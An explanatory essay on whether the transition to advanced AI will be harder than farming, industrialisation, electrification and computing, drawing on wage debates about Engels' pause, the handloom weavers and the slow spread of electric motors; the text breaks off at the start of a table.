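# Is the Transition to Advanced AI Harder Than Past Technological Transitions?

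## What is being compared, and what would make one transition harder than another?

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI systems that can do most paid mental work, including research, come into use and the economy, law and daily life reorganize around them. Today's systems do part of that work. Economists and AI researchers often compare this transition with earlier ones, such as the spread of farming, the Industrial Revolution and electrification, and they disagree about whether it will be harder to get through. A prominent recent comparison is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now*, a statement published on 13 July 2026 by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates.

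In the statement's few sentences, its signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". They name large-scale job displacement as a possible risk and major gains in living standards as a possible benefit. They hedge every claim about the future with "may" or "could", but they write without hedging that economists, policymakers and technology leaders "must act now" to understand the economics of such AI and to build institutions that steer it towards complementing people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, described the text as neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions, which seems right, since someone who gave the transformation a one-in-ten chance could sign it.

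Four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of Virginia, and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Within the week it had nearly 2,000 signatories, Axios reported in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen on the right, and included technologists such as Eric Schmidt and people with policy experience such as Jason Furman and Gina Raimondo. The chief economists of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, as did Daron Acemoglu, who has long been sceptical of large productivity claims for AI. Axios attributed this breadth to the text, which the organisers kept "tight and vague". The signatures are therefore good evidence that economists take the possibility seriously, but they do little to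 show how likely economists think it is.

Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, went further in the release that came with the statement. He said societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have "only a few years" to adapt to AI. Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, disagree. They see AI as a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy over decades, only as fast as firms, laws and habits change, and think societies can handle it largely with existing tools.

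Both sides are arguing about size and speed, which are different from difficulty. A cheap and complete cure for malaria would be a large, fast change that is pleasant to live through, while a slow change can make people miserable for centuries.

### The transitions in the comparison

Economists call steam, electricity and computers general-purpose technologies. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the definition Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave in 1995, under which such a technology spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and makes research and invention more productive in the industries that use it. The last property accounts for much of the eventual effect. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI has all three properties, and that the inventions it prompts in medicine, transport or science may in the long run matter more than the hours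 it saves directly.

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that three earlier general-purpose technologies, steam, electricity and information technology, had big effects on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. The IMF (2025) gave two reasons for the delay. Steam-powered industries were at first a small fraction of the economy, so even rapid gains in them had little effect on the economy as a whole. Firms also had to reorganise, moving workers into factories for steam, revamping production lines for electricity and reshaping offices for computing. Economists use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology from its first users to most people and firms, including the reorganisation this requires.

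Korinek's "decades to adapt" were simply how long diffusion took, and nobody set them aside for adapting. Much of the argument about AI is over whether reorganisation will be faster this time, or only invention.

Five earlier transitions supply the comparison:

- Farming began to replace foraging roughly 10,000 years ago, in what archaeologists call the Neolithic Revolution.
- Industrialisation began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, with coal, steam and the factory.
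- Electrification followed from the 1880s.
- Computing followed from the middle of the twentieth century.
- Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945.

Nuclear weapons differ from the other cases because they are not a general-purpose technology and did not change most people's working day. But they gave a few states the means to destroy much of civilisation, so they belong in any comparison about survival or agreement between rivals.

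People can disagree about where one transition ends and the next begins. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, treats AI as a key development within the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. On this view, AI is a later stage of a fifty-year-old transition rather than a new one, and some of the adaptation has presumably already happened.

The right comparison also depends on how far AI advances. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that some writers use "transformative AI" for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and others for something more drastic. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023) that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. If it stays one, history suggests broad economic, military and political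 change, which frictions will make gradual and staggered. If AI ultimately supplants human labour in most domains, he would call it a revolutionary technology, with the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions as its closest analogues.

*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview, gives his reasons more fully. The shifts to farming and industry changed the lives of nearly everyone who lived after them, and came with changes in political institutions, values, living standards and output. Garfinkel considers the industrial shift broadly positive, since it had some link to rising living standards and democracy. Farming seems to have brought sharper hierarchy, a move towards autocracy, more slavery and more disease. He argues that AI that did nearly all human work would change lives as deeply, because most people would then have little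 of economic value to offer, and it is easy to imagine that being bad for their incomes and political representation. Electrification did not raise this concern because it changed which work people did, but employers still needed people to do it.

This argument depends on whether AI will replace most labour. Garfinkel claims that it *could*, and someone who thinks it will not has no reason to look for a precedent earlier than electricity.

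### Three meanings of "harder"

People who call a transition hard can mean quite different things by it:

1. It does more harm to those who live through it, whatever it does for their descendants.
2. It carries a greater chance of a bad outcome that nobody can later undo.
3. People have less ability to steer it.

Most people who bring up the Industrial Revolution have in mind the harm to those alive at the time. One example is what the economist Robert Allen calls "Engels' pause", the decades of early British industrialisation in which output per worker grew much faster than real wages. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, argues that farming and industry both hurt the vast majority of the people they first affected, and that the benefits went to later generations. The essay acknowledges that vaccines, sanitation and infection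 control helped from the start, so a large technological change does not have to do harm first. Crafts disputes the claim about industry, denying that the first Industrial Revolution is a template for a technology that badly damages workers' living standards.

Lock-in is an outcome that later generations cannot undo, or can undo only at great cost. Extreme examples would be human extinction and a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. History offers few clear cases, which may be reassuring, or may partly reflect that nobody would be left to record an extinction. Garfinkel told Lempel that the United States constitution has shaped politics for more than two centuries, but that ancient Egypt was a dominant power for thousands of years and has left little mark on the present world. He was not confident that AI would lock in very much. He worried about the longer run, in which people step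 back from running the economy and politics and embed their values and institutions in software. Such software could be much harder to change than a constitution.

Steering is the meaning of "harder" that people most often overlook, because they tend to assume that somebody can influence any important event. Garfinkel gives the counter-example of a well-meaning person in 1750 who knows that industrialisation is coming and wants it to go well for people in 2000. This person could perhaps help inventions spread faster or try to influence which country takes the lead. But England's dominance had faded within about 200 years, and even a large organisation probably could not have changed much. Someone in 10,000 BC would have had even less chance of steering the shift to farming, which was so slow that the people living through it probably did not notice it.

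It also matters who steers the technology. A few executives and ministers may be able to direct it while everyone else can only put up with it. Public participation means the ways people who are not officials, experts or company staff can influence decisions, from votes and campaigns to citizens' assemblies, in which a group chosen by lot to mirror the population hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. One argument for participation is that it may improve decisions. Another is that it gives them legitimacy, meaning that the people bound by them, including those who disagree, have a reason to accept them.

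A transition can be harder in one of these senses and easier in another, as industrialisation and nuclear weapons show. Industrialisation packed people into unhealthy cities, where mortality rose in the middle of the nineteenth century. No single government could have stopped it, but it did not threaten human extinction. Nuclear weapons killed well over 100,000 people in two cities in August 1945, and no state has used one in war since. A few governments control them. Daily life went on much as before for most people, but a single day's use of these weapons could now do damage that no later generation could repair. Nuclear weapons therefore did less harm than industrialisation to the people who lived through their arrival and were easier for governments to control, but they carried a far greater risk of irreversible harm.

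### Six factors to check

People can observe, or at least estimate, features of a transition that make the harm, the permanence or the loss of control more likely, even though they can't observe "hardness" directly.

Speed is the pace of the change relative to the time people need to retrain, move house or pass a law. The extreme case is an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability rises rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. Garfinkel argues that gradual change gives warning, because small failures come before large ones, and gives institutions time to form. He concedes, using the example of climate change, that warning is not enough. But he would still rather know how far the climate will shift over a given period than wake up one day to find it transformed.

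Breadth is the share of the economy, and of the world, that changes at the same time. It matters because people who lose one trade need another that machines have not yet reached. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) argues that farming and industry began in particular sectors and places, whereas AI spreads through nearly every industry and around the world from the start. That claim is about where AI is available. The amount of work it has changed in those places is measured separately and is usually smaller.

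Whether people keep a role depends on how quickly machines take over their tasks (displacement) compared with how quickly new tasks for people are created (reinstatement). A transition that displaces many workers may still be bearable if new tasks appear quickly and the same workers can do them.

A transition is also harder if people can't easily correct mistakes. When a steam boiler burst, engineers could examine the wreck and build the next one better, and the failure didn't spread to other boilers in the meantime. A technology is more dangerous if its failures are hard to see, spread before anyone can respond, or remove the means of fixing them.

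A transition is harder when more rival states or firms must hold back before restraint does any good. One government can limit working hours in its own factories, though it loses some trade, but limiting a weapon requires cooperation from nearly everyone able to build it.

The last factor is a society's capacity to respond, which includes its courts, schools, regulators, welfare systems and habits of public argument. This capacity can offset the other factors. Layoffs on the same scale cause less hardship in a country with unemployment insurance than they did in Manchester in 1840.

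Speed, breadth and the loss of a role mostly affect how much harm a transition does, while uncorrectable mistakes and uncooperative rivals mostly affect whether its outcomes are irreversible. All six factors affect how much anyone can steer the transition, which is one reason steering is harder to judge than harm or irreversibility.

### How far history can help

The historical record holds only two transitions of the deepest kind and a few lesser ones, and each differs from the others in dozens of ways. The LessWrong essayist, who argues from this record, admits that with so few cases, a person's views about what is different this time could easily outweigh the historical average. It is also unclear which cases to average. If advanced AI is more like the emergence of a smarter species than like a new machine, technological revolutions are the wrong cases to use.

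The early evidence is also weak. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel investigated whether economic growth tended to speed up all the way from the Neolithic Revolution to the twentieth century. Some of the ancient population estimates he consulted are based on charcoal remains.

The comparison also suffers from survivorship bias, because historians can study only the transitions that humanity survived. Even if one transition in three wiped out the species going through it, the survivors would see only successes in their own past. Humanity's record of survival is therefore weak evidence about the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, as are the decades without a nuclear war since 1945. The bias is milder for harm that humanity survives, because ruined towns and falling wages leave records. But the peoples whom farmers and industrial empires displaced left fewer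 records than the farmers and empires did.

People also choose analogies that suit them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, observed that people already use analogies for AI to justify proposals for governing it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) says that if AI resembles electricity or computing, regulation can take hold gradually, but if it marks a real break, familiar laws and tools of government could soon be obsolete. Even the same analogy can support opposite conclusions. Korinek cites the steam engine to argue that institutions must prepare early. In response to the statement, John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said he was glad no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and that those who steered nuclear power had "destroyed it".

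The LessWrong essayist is unusually frank about having reached the conclusion before looking for further cases. The essayist asked ChatGPT about the near-term impact of five great technologies, and it listed benefits. The essayist then asked for the case that each had been a net negative for most of those affected, admitting that the question was leading, and ChatGPT supplied one.

Arguing from mechanisms is a partial remedy. Someone who argues that AI will hurt workers because the Industrial Revolution did is inferring from a single case, and a critic can answer with a different case. Someone arguing from mechanisms would say that mechanisation hurt handloom weavers because machines took over their trade faster than they could find other work at similar pay, and researchers can look for that process in the payroll data of 2026.

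## How hard were the agricultural and industrial transitions for those who lived through them?

Farming and industrialisation changed nearly everyone's life, so any claim that AI will be harder to live through should be tested against them. The evidence of how farming affected people comes mostly from skeletons. For British industrialisation there are wage records, price lists and parliamentary inquiries, but economists still disagree about how to interpret them.

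### What farming did to bodies

Adult height is a rough measure of how well people ate and how often they were ill as children. In many places it fell when farming replaced foraging. A systematic review cited in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* found declining stature in 14 analyses from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. South Asia had one of the larger falls, with male height dropping by about 9 cm according to an estimate quoted in *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians*.

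Diet and disease both seem to have contributed to early farmers' poor health. Early farmers depended on fewer foods, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, so they ate a narrower range of nutrients and ran a greater risk of famine. They also lived in permanent villages, where infections spread more easily. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) examined 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that early farmers' growth was impaired and that growth then improved only gradually, over about 6,000 years.

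Farming probably meant more work as well. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that farmers are sometimes more active than foragers and that their children generally start work earlier. Among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, more time spent farming is associated with less time sitting at leisure. Researchers traditionally took the weakening of leg bones across the transition as a sign that settled farmers moved around less, but this evidence from living populations suggests that bones are a poor guide to workload. Organised violence also increased. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* (Fibiger, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) argues that growing competition and inequality in farming societies fostered conflict on a larger scale.

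This account has important exceptions, since in some regions height stayed the same or rose. At Çatalhöyük, an early farming settlement in what is now Turkey, people grew much as well-nourished people do today, according to evidence cited in *3D enamel profilometry reveals faster growth but similar stress severity*. Farming also can't have caused the whole decline if, as *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* reports, bodies in many regions began shrinking before anyone there farmed.

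A deeper difficulty is the osteological paradox. Disease takes time to mark a bone, so someone who dies quickly leaves an unmarked skeleton, while someone hardy enough to survive for years leaves a scarred one. Healthier populations can therefore leave behind sicker-looking skeletons (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, *From Optimism to Opportunity*, 2026). The paradox may also affect height, because the average adult gets shorter if more sickly children survive to adulthood. That seems unlikely to explain a fall of 9 cm, but the paradox is a reason to treat the skeletal evidence as only suggestive.

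The change was also very slow. In India, according to *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India*, food production began to replace foraging about 8,000 years ago but became the main way of life only about 4,000 years ago in the fertile north, and later still in the south. Even if men had lost those 9 cm in a single millennium, each generation would have been only about 2 mm shorter than its parents. Nobody suddenly lost a livelihood, and people had no way of knowing that they were, on average, somewhat sicker than their distant ancestors and probably worked harder.

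Farming populations also grew much larger, because farming fed many more people, though less well, and settled women had children closer together. Someone who counts the additional lives as a benefit will judge the transition more favorably than someone who looks only at average health.

### Engels' pause

Britain industrialised within a few generations, fast enough for people to notice. Robert Allen (2009) estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by 12%. If both had grown at a steady rate, someone who worked for forty of those years would have seen output per worker grow by 29% and real wages by 8%. Allen called this period of slow wage growth "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book on the English working class described industrialists growing rich while wages stood still.

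On Allen's figures, real wages did not grow at all in the middle of the period, between 1800 and 1830. Later, they began to grow faster than output per worker. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%, or roughly 1.3% and 1.1% a year.

Allen explains the lag in wages without assuming that employers behaved especially badly. The new machines raised the return on capital from near 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of their profits and invested them in more machines and buildings. Wages began to keep pace only when the stock of capital had caught up with what the new technology required. In the meantime, profits rose from about a fifth of national income to more than two fifths, while labour's share fell from about 60% to about half.

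There are competing estimates for every number in this account. Allen's 12% comes from a wage series by Charles Feinstein, but other economic historians, including Gregory Clark and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, have found much faster growth. Crafts (2020) compares the estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* and corrects Allen's figure for output. The yearly rates below are calculated from Crafts's totals.

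| Growth between 1780 and 1840 | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% | 0.63% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% | 0.55% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% | 0.19% |
| Real wages, Feinstein's pay data with Allen's price index | 18% | 0.28% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | 0.50% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% | 0.64% |

Clark's wage series shows no pause in wage growth, and Humphries and Weisdorf's shows a slight one. Allen rejects Clark's figures. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of these higher series, even though they would have helped his case against Allen.

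Crafts argues instead that Allen used the wrong prices to measure how workers and owners divided the national income. Comparing wages with the prices of what workers bought shows how well they lived, but measuring their share of income requires the prices of everything the economy produced. The two sets of prices diverged because manufactured exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper. When measured with the prices of all output, labour's share of national income was 56% in 1800 and 59% in 1840. Profits grew from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landlords, whose share fell from 22% to under 9%.

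The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that favours rapid innovation, draws a stronger conclusion in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. The paper is a polemic, but its main objection is serious. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, so there was little new income to share. Britain also had war debts to service and a run of bad harvests. ITIF goes too far in adding that there was not enough new output for owners to capture either, since capital's share of national income rose from 17% in 1770 to 24% in 1830 on Crafts's own figures. Still, slow growth explains a good part of the slow rise in wages.

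Britain's population grew by 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the older economy could have sustained without wages falling. Crafts calculates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Real wages rose by 12% instead, which he considers "really quite a good outcome".

Allen and Crafts agree that real earnings rose little for ordinary workers. Even in the series Crafts uses, earnings were only 14% higher in 1830 than in 1770. The two disagree about whether machinery was to blame, which matters a great deal for the comparison with AI. If productivity barely grew, the Industrial Revolution is a poor test of what happens to wages when machines raise output quickly.

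### The handloom weavers

An average wage can stay the same while some people prosper and others lose nearly everything. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) examines one group that lost out, the people who wove cotton cloth on handlooms, mostly at home.

Mechanisation at first helped weavers, because machines transformed spinning before weaving. Turning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795. The cheap yarn created a need for more weavers, and many displaced spinners took up the loom, which cost little and was easy to learn. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Many economists of the time concluded that machinery would always be this painless. David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, told the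 House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour.

By then the weavers' pay had collapsed. They earned an average of 240 old pence, or one pound, a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820, a fall of about 6% a year. By 1830 they earned 75 pence. In 1806 they had made twice as much as workers in cotton factories, and by 1820 they made a fifth less. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers tried to make up the difference by working longer, and by the 1830s many seem to have worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week. Ricardo changed his mind about machinery, and in 1821 he added a chapter to his main work conceding that it could harm workers.

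Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, a weaving machine that needed a factory to house it, for the harm to handloom weavers, but the timing only partly fits. In 1820 Britain had 14,150 power looms, which were hardly faster than handlooms, and 240,000 handloom weavers, over 50,000 more than in 1806. Much of the early damage probably came from overcrowding, since almost anyone could enter the trade. Power looms then destroyed most of what remained. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two improved power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a handloom weaver at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms. Crafts calls the effect on the weavers "devastating" and counts only 43,000 left in 1850.

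Many handloom weavers stayed in their badly paid trade partly because they had few places to go. Cotton factories did not expand fast enough before the 1820s to absorb them, and preferred to hire women and children, who cost less and were easier to control. Handloom weavers outnumbered cotton factory workers until 1833, according to a chart in the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*.

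Many weavers also hated the idea of factory work. The historian E. P. Thompson, on whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw, described families who worked together at home, talked and sang at the loom, and chose when to eat. A factory worker gave that up for long shifts under an overseer. If tens of thousands of people accepted near-starvation to avoid factory work, wage figures must understate how much the change hurt those who could not avoid it.

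Acemoglu and Johnson find little sign before the 1830s that cheaper cloth created work elsewhere. Economists usually expect it to, because customers can spend what they save on other things, but clothing was a small part of household spending, so cheaper cloth freed little money. More weaving required more yarn, but machines already did most of the spinning. Although coal mining was also growing, miners earned the same money wage in 1822 as in 1800.

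A machine can raise output per worker without making an additional worker more valuable to an employer. A factory with ten new looms and two minders produces a lot per worker but may have no use for a third minder. Wages depend on how valuable that additional worker would be, and also on bargaining power, which British workers hardly had. The law forbade them to form unions, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. Factory owners agreed, without being prosecuted, not to hire workers who had left another mill nearby.

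### What improved conditions, and when

Real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. For Acemoglu and Johnson, the decisive economic change was that technology began to create work as well as remove it. Railways and heavy industry needed workers for design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs that had barely existed before. They date this change mainly to the years after 1850, but Crafts sees it earlier. The number of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 253,000 in 1798 (under 9% of all families) to 649,000 in 1846 (more than 15%), though middle-aged weavers probably got few of those jobs.

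Politics changed more slowly. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand parliamentary reform, many of them angry about weavers' wages, and cavalry charged the crowd. Up to 18 people died in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. The Reform Act of 1832 gave Manchester its first members of Parliament, but most working men did not get the vote until the Acts of 1867 and 1884. Parliament lifted the outright ban on unions in 1824 but did not give them secure legal status until the 1870s.

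Britain's first child-labour laws had little effect because they were poorly enforced. An Act of 1802 limited apprentices in textile mills to twelve hours a day, and an Act of 1819 barred children under nine from cotton mills. Both left enforcement to local magistrates and their unpaid visitors, and mill owners largely ignored them. The Factory Act of 1833 applied to most textile mills and limited children under thirteen to 48 hours a week. More importantly, it created paid inspectors who answered to the national government and had the power to enter mills. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* calls it arguably one of the first enforceable child-labour rules for factories anywhere. Enforcement was still thin, with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. It had taken Parliament 31 years from its first law to pass one that had much effect, and 64 years had passed since Richard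 Arkwright patented his spinning machine.

Public health took even longer to improve. Leeds grew from 53,000 people to 123,000 between 1801 and 1831, and nobody built enough sewers to match. In parts of Manchester, 33 privies served 7,095 people. Living conditions in the cities may have kept worsening into the 1850s, even though wages had been rising for years. John Snow traced a cholera outbreak to its source in 1854, but Parliament did not pass a comprehensive Public Health Act until 1875.

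These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. If Allen is right, wages would have risen once investment had caught up, even without votes or unions. His explanation does not account for clean water or shorter hours for children, which the market had not supplied and people obtained through politics. All these changes came too late for the weavers. A weaver who was 30 when pay began its long decline in 1806 would have been 57 when the Factory Act passed, and the Act did not cover people who worked at home.

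### Harms outside Britain

British wage series leave out the people who grew the cotton for Britain's mills. The American crop rose from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821 and became Lancashire's main supply, with enslaved people doing most of the work. Acemoglu and Johnson criticise economic historians who credit this growth to enterprising planters and the cotton gin but leave out the harsher regime on the plantations and the forced migration of enslaved people across the Deep South. The number of people enslaved in the United States rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

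American slavery was well over a century old when the first cotton mill opened, but few historians dispute that the mills' demand for cotton did much to make it profitable and spread it westwards. This outcome was not inevitable, since planters and legislators chose to meet the demand with slave labour.

Colonial conquest is harder to attribute to industrialization. The East India Company took control of Bengal in the 1750s and 1760s, before there were factories to supply. In the nineteenth century, steamships, railways and modern guns made conquest much cheaper, particularly in Africa, but historians disagree about how much this mattered compared with older motives such as rivalry between states. India's hand spinners and weavers also lost markets to Lancashire's machines. They suffered much as English weavers did, but had no prospect of electing members of the Parliament that governed their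 trade.

### How high the bar is

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* claims that both transitions harmed the vast majority of those "immediately affected". For farming, this is plausible as a statement about average health, although "immediately" doesn't fit a change that took millennia. For industrializing Britain, the claim is too strong. The essay puts more than a third of the British population in factories in 1840, but in figures Crafts cites, textiles, metals and machine-making together made up 13.4% of employment even in 1851. Most people worked in jobs that the new machines had barely changed. Their wages grew slowly or not at all, which was disappointing but did not ruin them.

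Some of the misery also predated industrialisation. A commenter on the essay objected that large cities had been deadly since Roman times, and that children had always worked because their families were too poor to manage otherwise. The essayist replied that pollution still did great harm in the places that industrialised early.

The essay is right that long-run gains do not settle the question. Median wages eventually rose at least 15- to 20-fold, according to ITIF, but a weaver who died poor in 1835 got nothing from that increase. The essay also observes that a disruptive technology can help people first and hurt them later. This happened to the weavers, who would have had good reason to welcome machinery in 1795.

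AI would be harder than industrialisation on the average worker in a rich country only if average wages fell and stayed down for a good part of a working life. Real wage growth of 0.2% a year for sixty years would only equal the worst common estimate for Britain during industrialisation. Something similar has happened since, and few people call it a catastrophe. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) finds that average real wages in Britain and America were flat and wage inequality rose both in 1770–1840 and after 1970.

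The people hit worst, the weavers of Lancashire, lost about 60% of their pay in fourteen years and could find little other work. AI could be worse if it did the same to many occupations at once, or did it in three years instead of fourteen. But the weavers also had much less to fall back on. Losing half of a modern professional salary would be a severe blow, but it would rarely mean hunger, as it did in Lancashire. The transition to AI would therefore have to be very severe to cause as much suffering in rich countries, but considerably less severe to take as large a share of what people had.

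The hardship of industrialisation is most difficult to exceed if the comparison counts everyone it affected, including the people enslaved on cotton plantations. Their enslavement was far worse than anything in most forecasts about AI and jobs, including the pessimistic ones. The AI transition could be worse only through another kind of harm, such as mass death or lasting subjugation.

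## Is AI spreading faster than steam, electricity and computers did?

The handloom weavers' pay collapsed over fourteen years. Whether AI could make other workers' pay collapse faster depends partly on how fast it spreads. Americans took up AI chatbots faster than they took up personal computers. But trying a tool is much quicker than reorganising a business around it. Much of the gain from electricity came from reorganising, which took about forty years.

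### Why the electric motor took forty years

Thomas Edison began distributing electric power in New York in 1882. At the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, another economist, thought electricity's slow start could explain why. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he pointed out that someone looking for the benefits of electricity in 1900 would have been just as disappointed.

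A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long shafts connected to the machines by belts. Owners had to put certain machines close to the engine, even if that meant carrying half-finished goods back and forth. When they first electrified, they typically replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left everything else alone. Productivity barely improved, according to the History News Network. Many factories then used "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a cluster of machines.

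The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that this removed the need for heavy overhead shafts, so factories could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of production. Materials moved through faster, and managers could rearrange one department without cutting power to the rest. Workers who could start and stop their own machines also had more decisions to make, so firms had to change how they hired and trained people.

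Owners had sensible reasons to wait. Their old factories still worked, and scrapping them would have lost money. Electricity from the grid became cheap only after about 1914, when regional utilities built large power stations and linked them up. They could do this partly because individual towns no longer regulated them. During the investment boom of the 1920s, owners built new factories designed around unit drive. Devine (1983) estimates that electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery by 1929, which was 45 years after a factory first used one.

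The effect on productivity was large when it came. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, had grown by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was probably only part of that cause. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. The industries that adopted unit drive most widely improved the most. David and Wright estimate from this pattern that unit drive accounted for 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's yearly productivity growth, about half of the acceleration.

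An office that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles a factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor. But the comparison may exaggerate how long AI will take to spread, because a brick factory lasts for decades, while a company can replace its software in a few years. AI should spread faster if old buildings were the main obstacle to electrification. But if the main obstacle was working out how to run a factory in a new way, which took years of experiment in one industry after another, the delay could be long again.

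### How much steam, electricity and computers added to growth

Nicholas Crafts, the economic historian who disputed Allen's account of wages, compared the three technologies in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). He used growth accounting, a method that divides economic growth among its sources. A new technology contributes in three ways:

- Firms invest in the new equipment. The contribution is the growth rate of that equipment multiplied by the share of national income it earns.
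- Producers get better at making the equipment or supplying its services. The contribution is their productivity growth multiplied by their share of output.
- Users find better ways of working with the equipment, as factory owners did in the 1920s. Economists call these gains spillovers, and they are the hardest part to measure.

Even a fast-growing technology adds little to economic growth at first, because it is a small part of the economy. Britain's stock of railway capital grew by 17.5% a year between 1830 and 1860, but it earned only 0.9% of national income, so investment in railways added 0.16 percentage points a year to growth.

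The steam figures below come from Crafts's later and more detailed study, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). They measure growth in output per worker, while the other figures measure growth in total output, but this makes little difference to the comparison.

| Technology | Period | Contribution to yearly growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
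| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Steam and electricity spread slowly for different reasons. For decades, steam engines were not good enough. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. A unit of steam power cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost fell to £8 by 1870, after engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high pressure. Even then, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any. Crafts estimates that steam took about 80 years from its invention to have a large effect, and electricity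 about 40.

Computers affected growth sooner than steam did. In the 1970s and 1980s, when Solow could not find their effect in the productivity statistics, they were already adding more to growth than steam ever had. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected such a large effect so soon.

His figures somewhat favor computers, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality and nobody has done this for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year to the figure for computers. Without it, computers before 1995 would be roughly level with electricity and still far ahead of steam. The figures also don't measure how much slower growth would have been without each technology, because investors would have put their money into something else.

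The delays seem to have become shorter, but three cases are too few to establish a trend, and each technology had its own reasons for delay. In the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts predicted that AI would affect productivity sooner than steam or electricity had, because rich countries now spend more on research and have better capital markets.

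### Why better AI might not mean faster change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually. They divide the path from research to social change into stages and argue that factors outside the laboratory limit the speed of most of them. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave a way to measure each stage.

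| Stage | What happens | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
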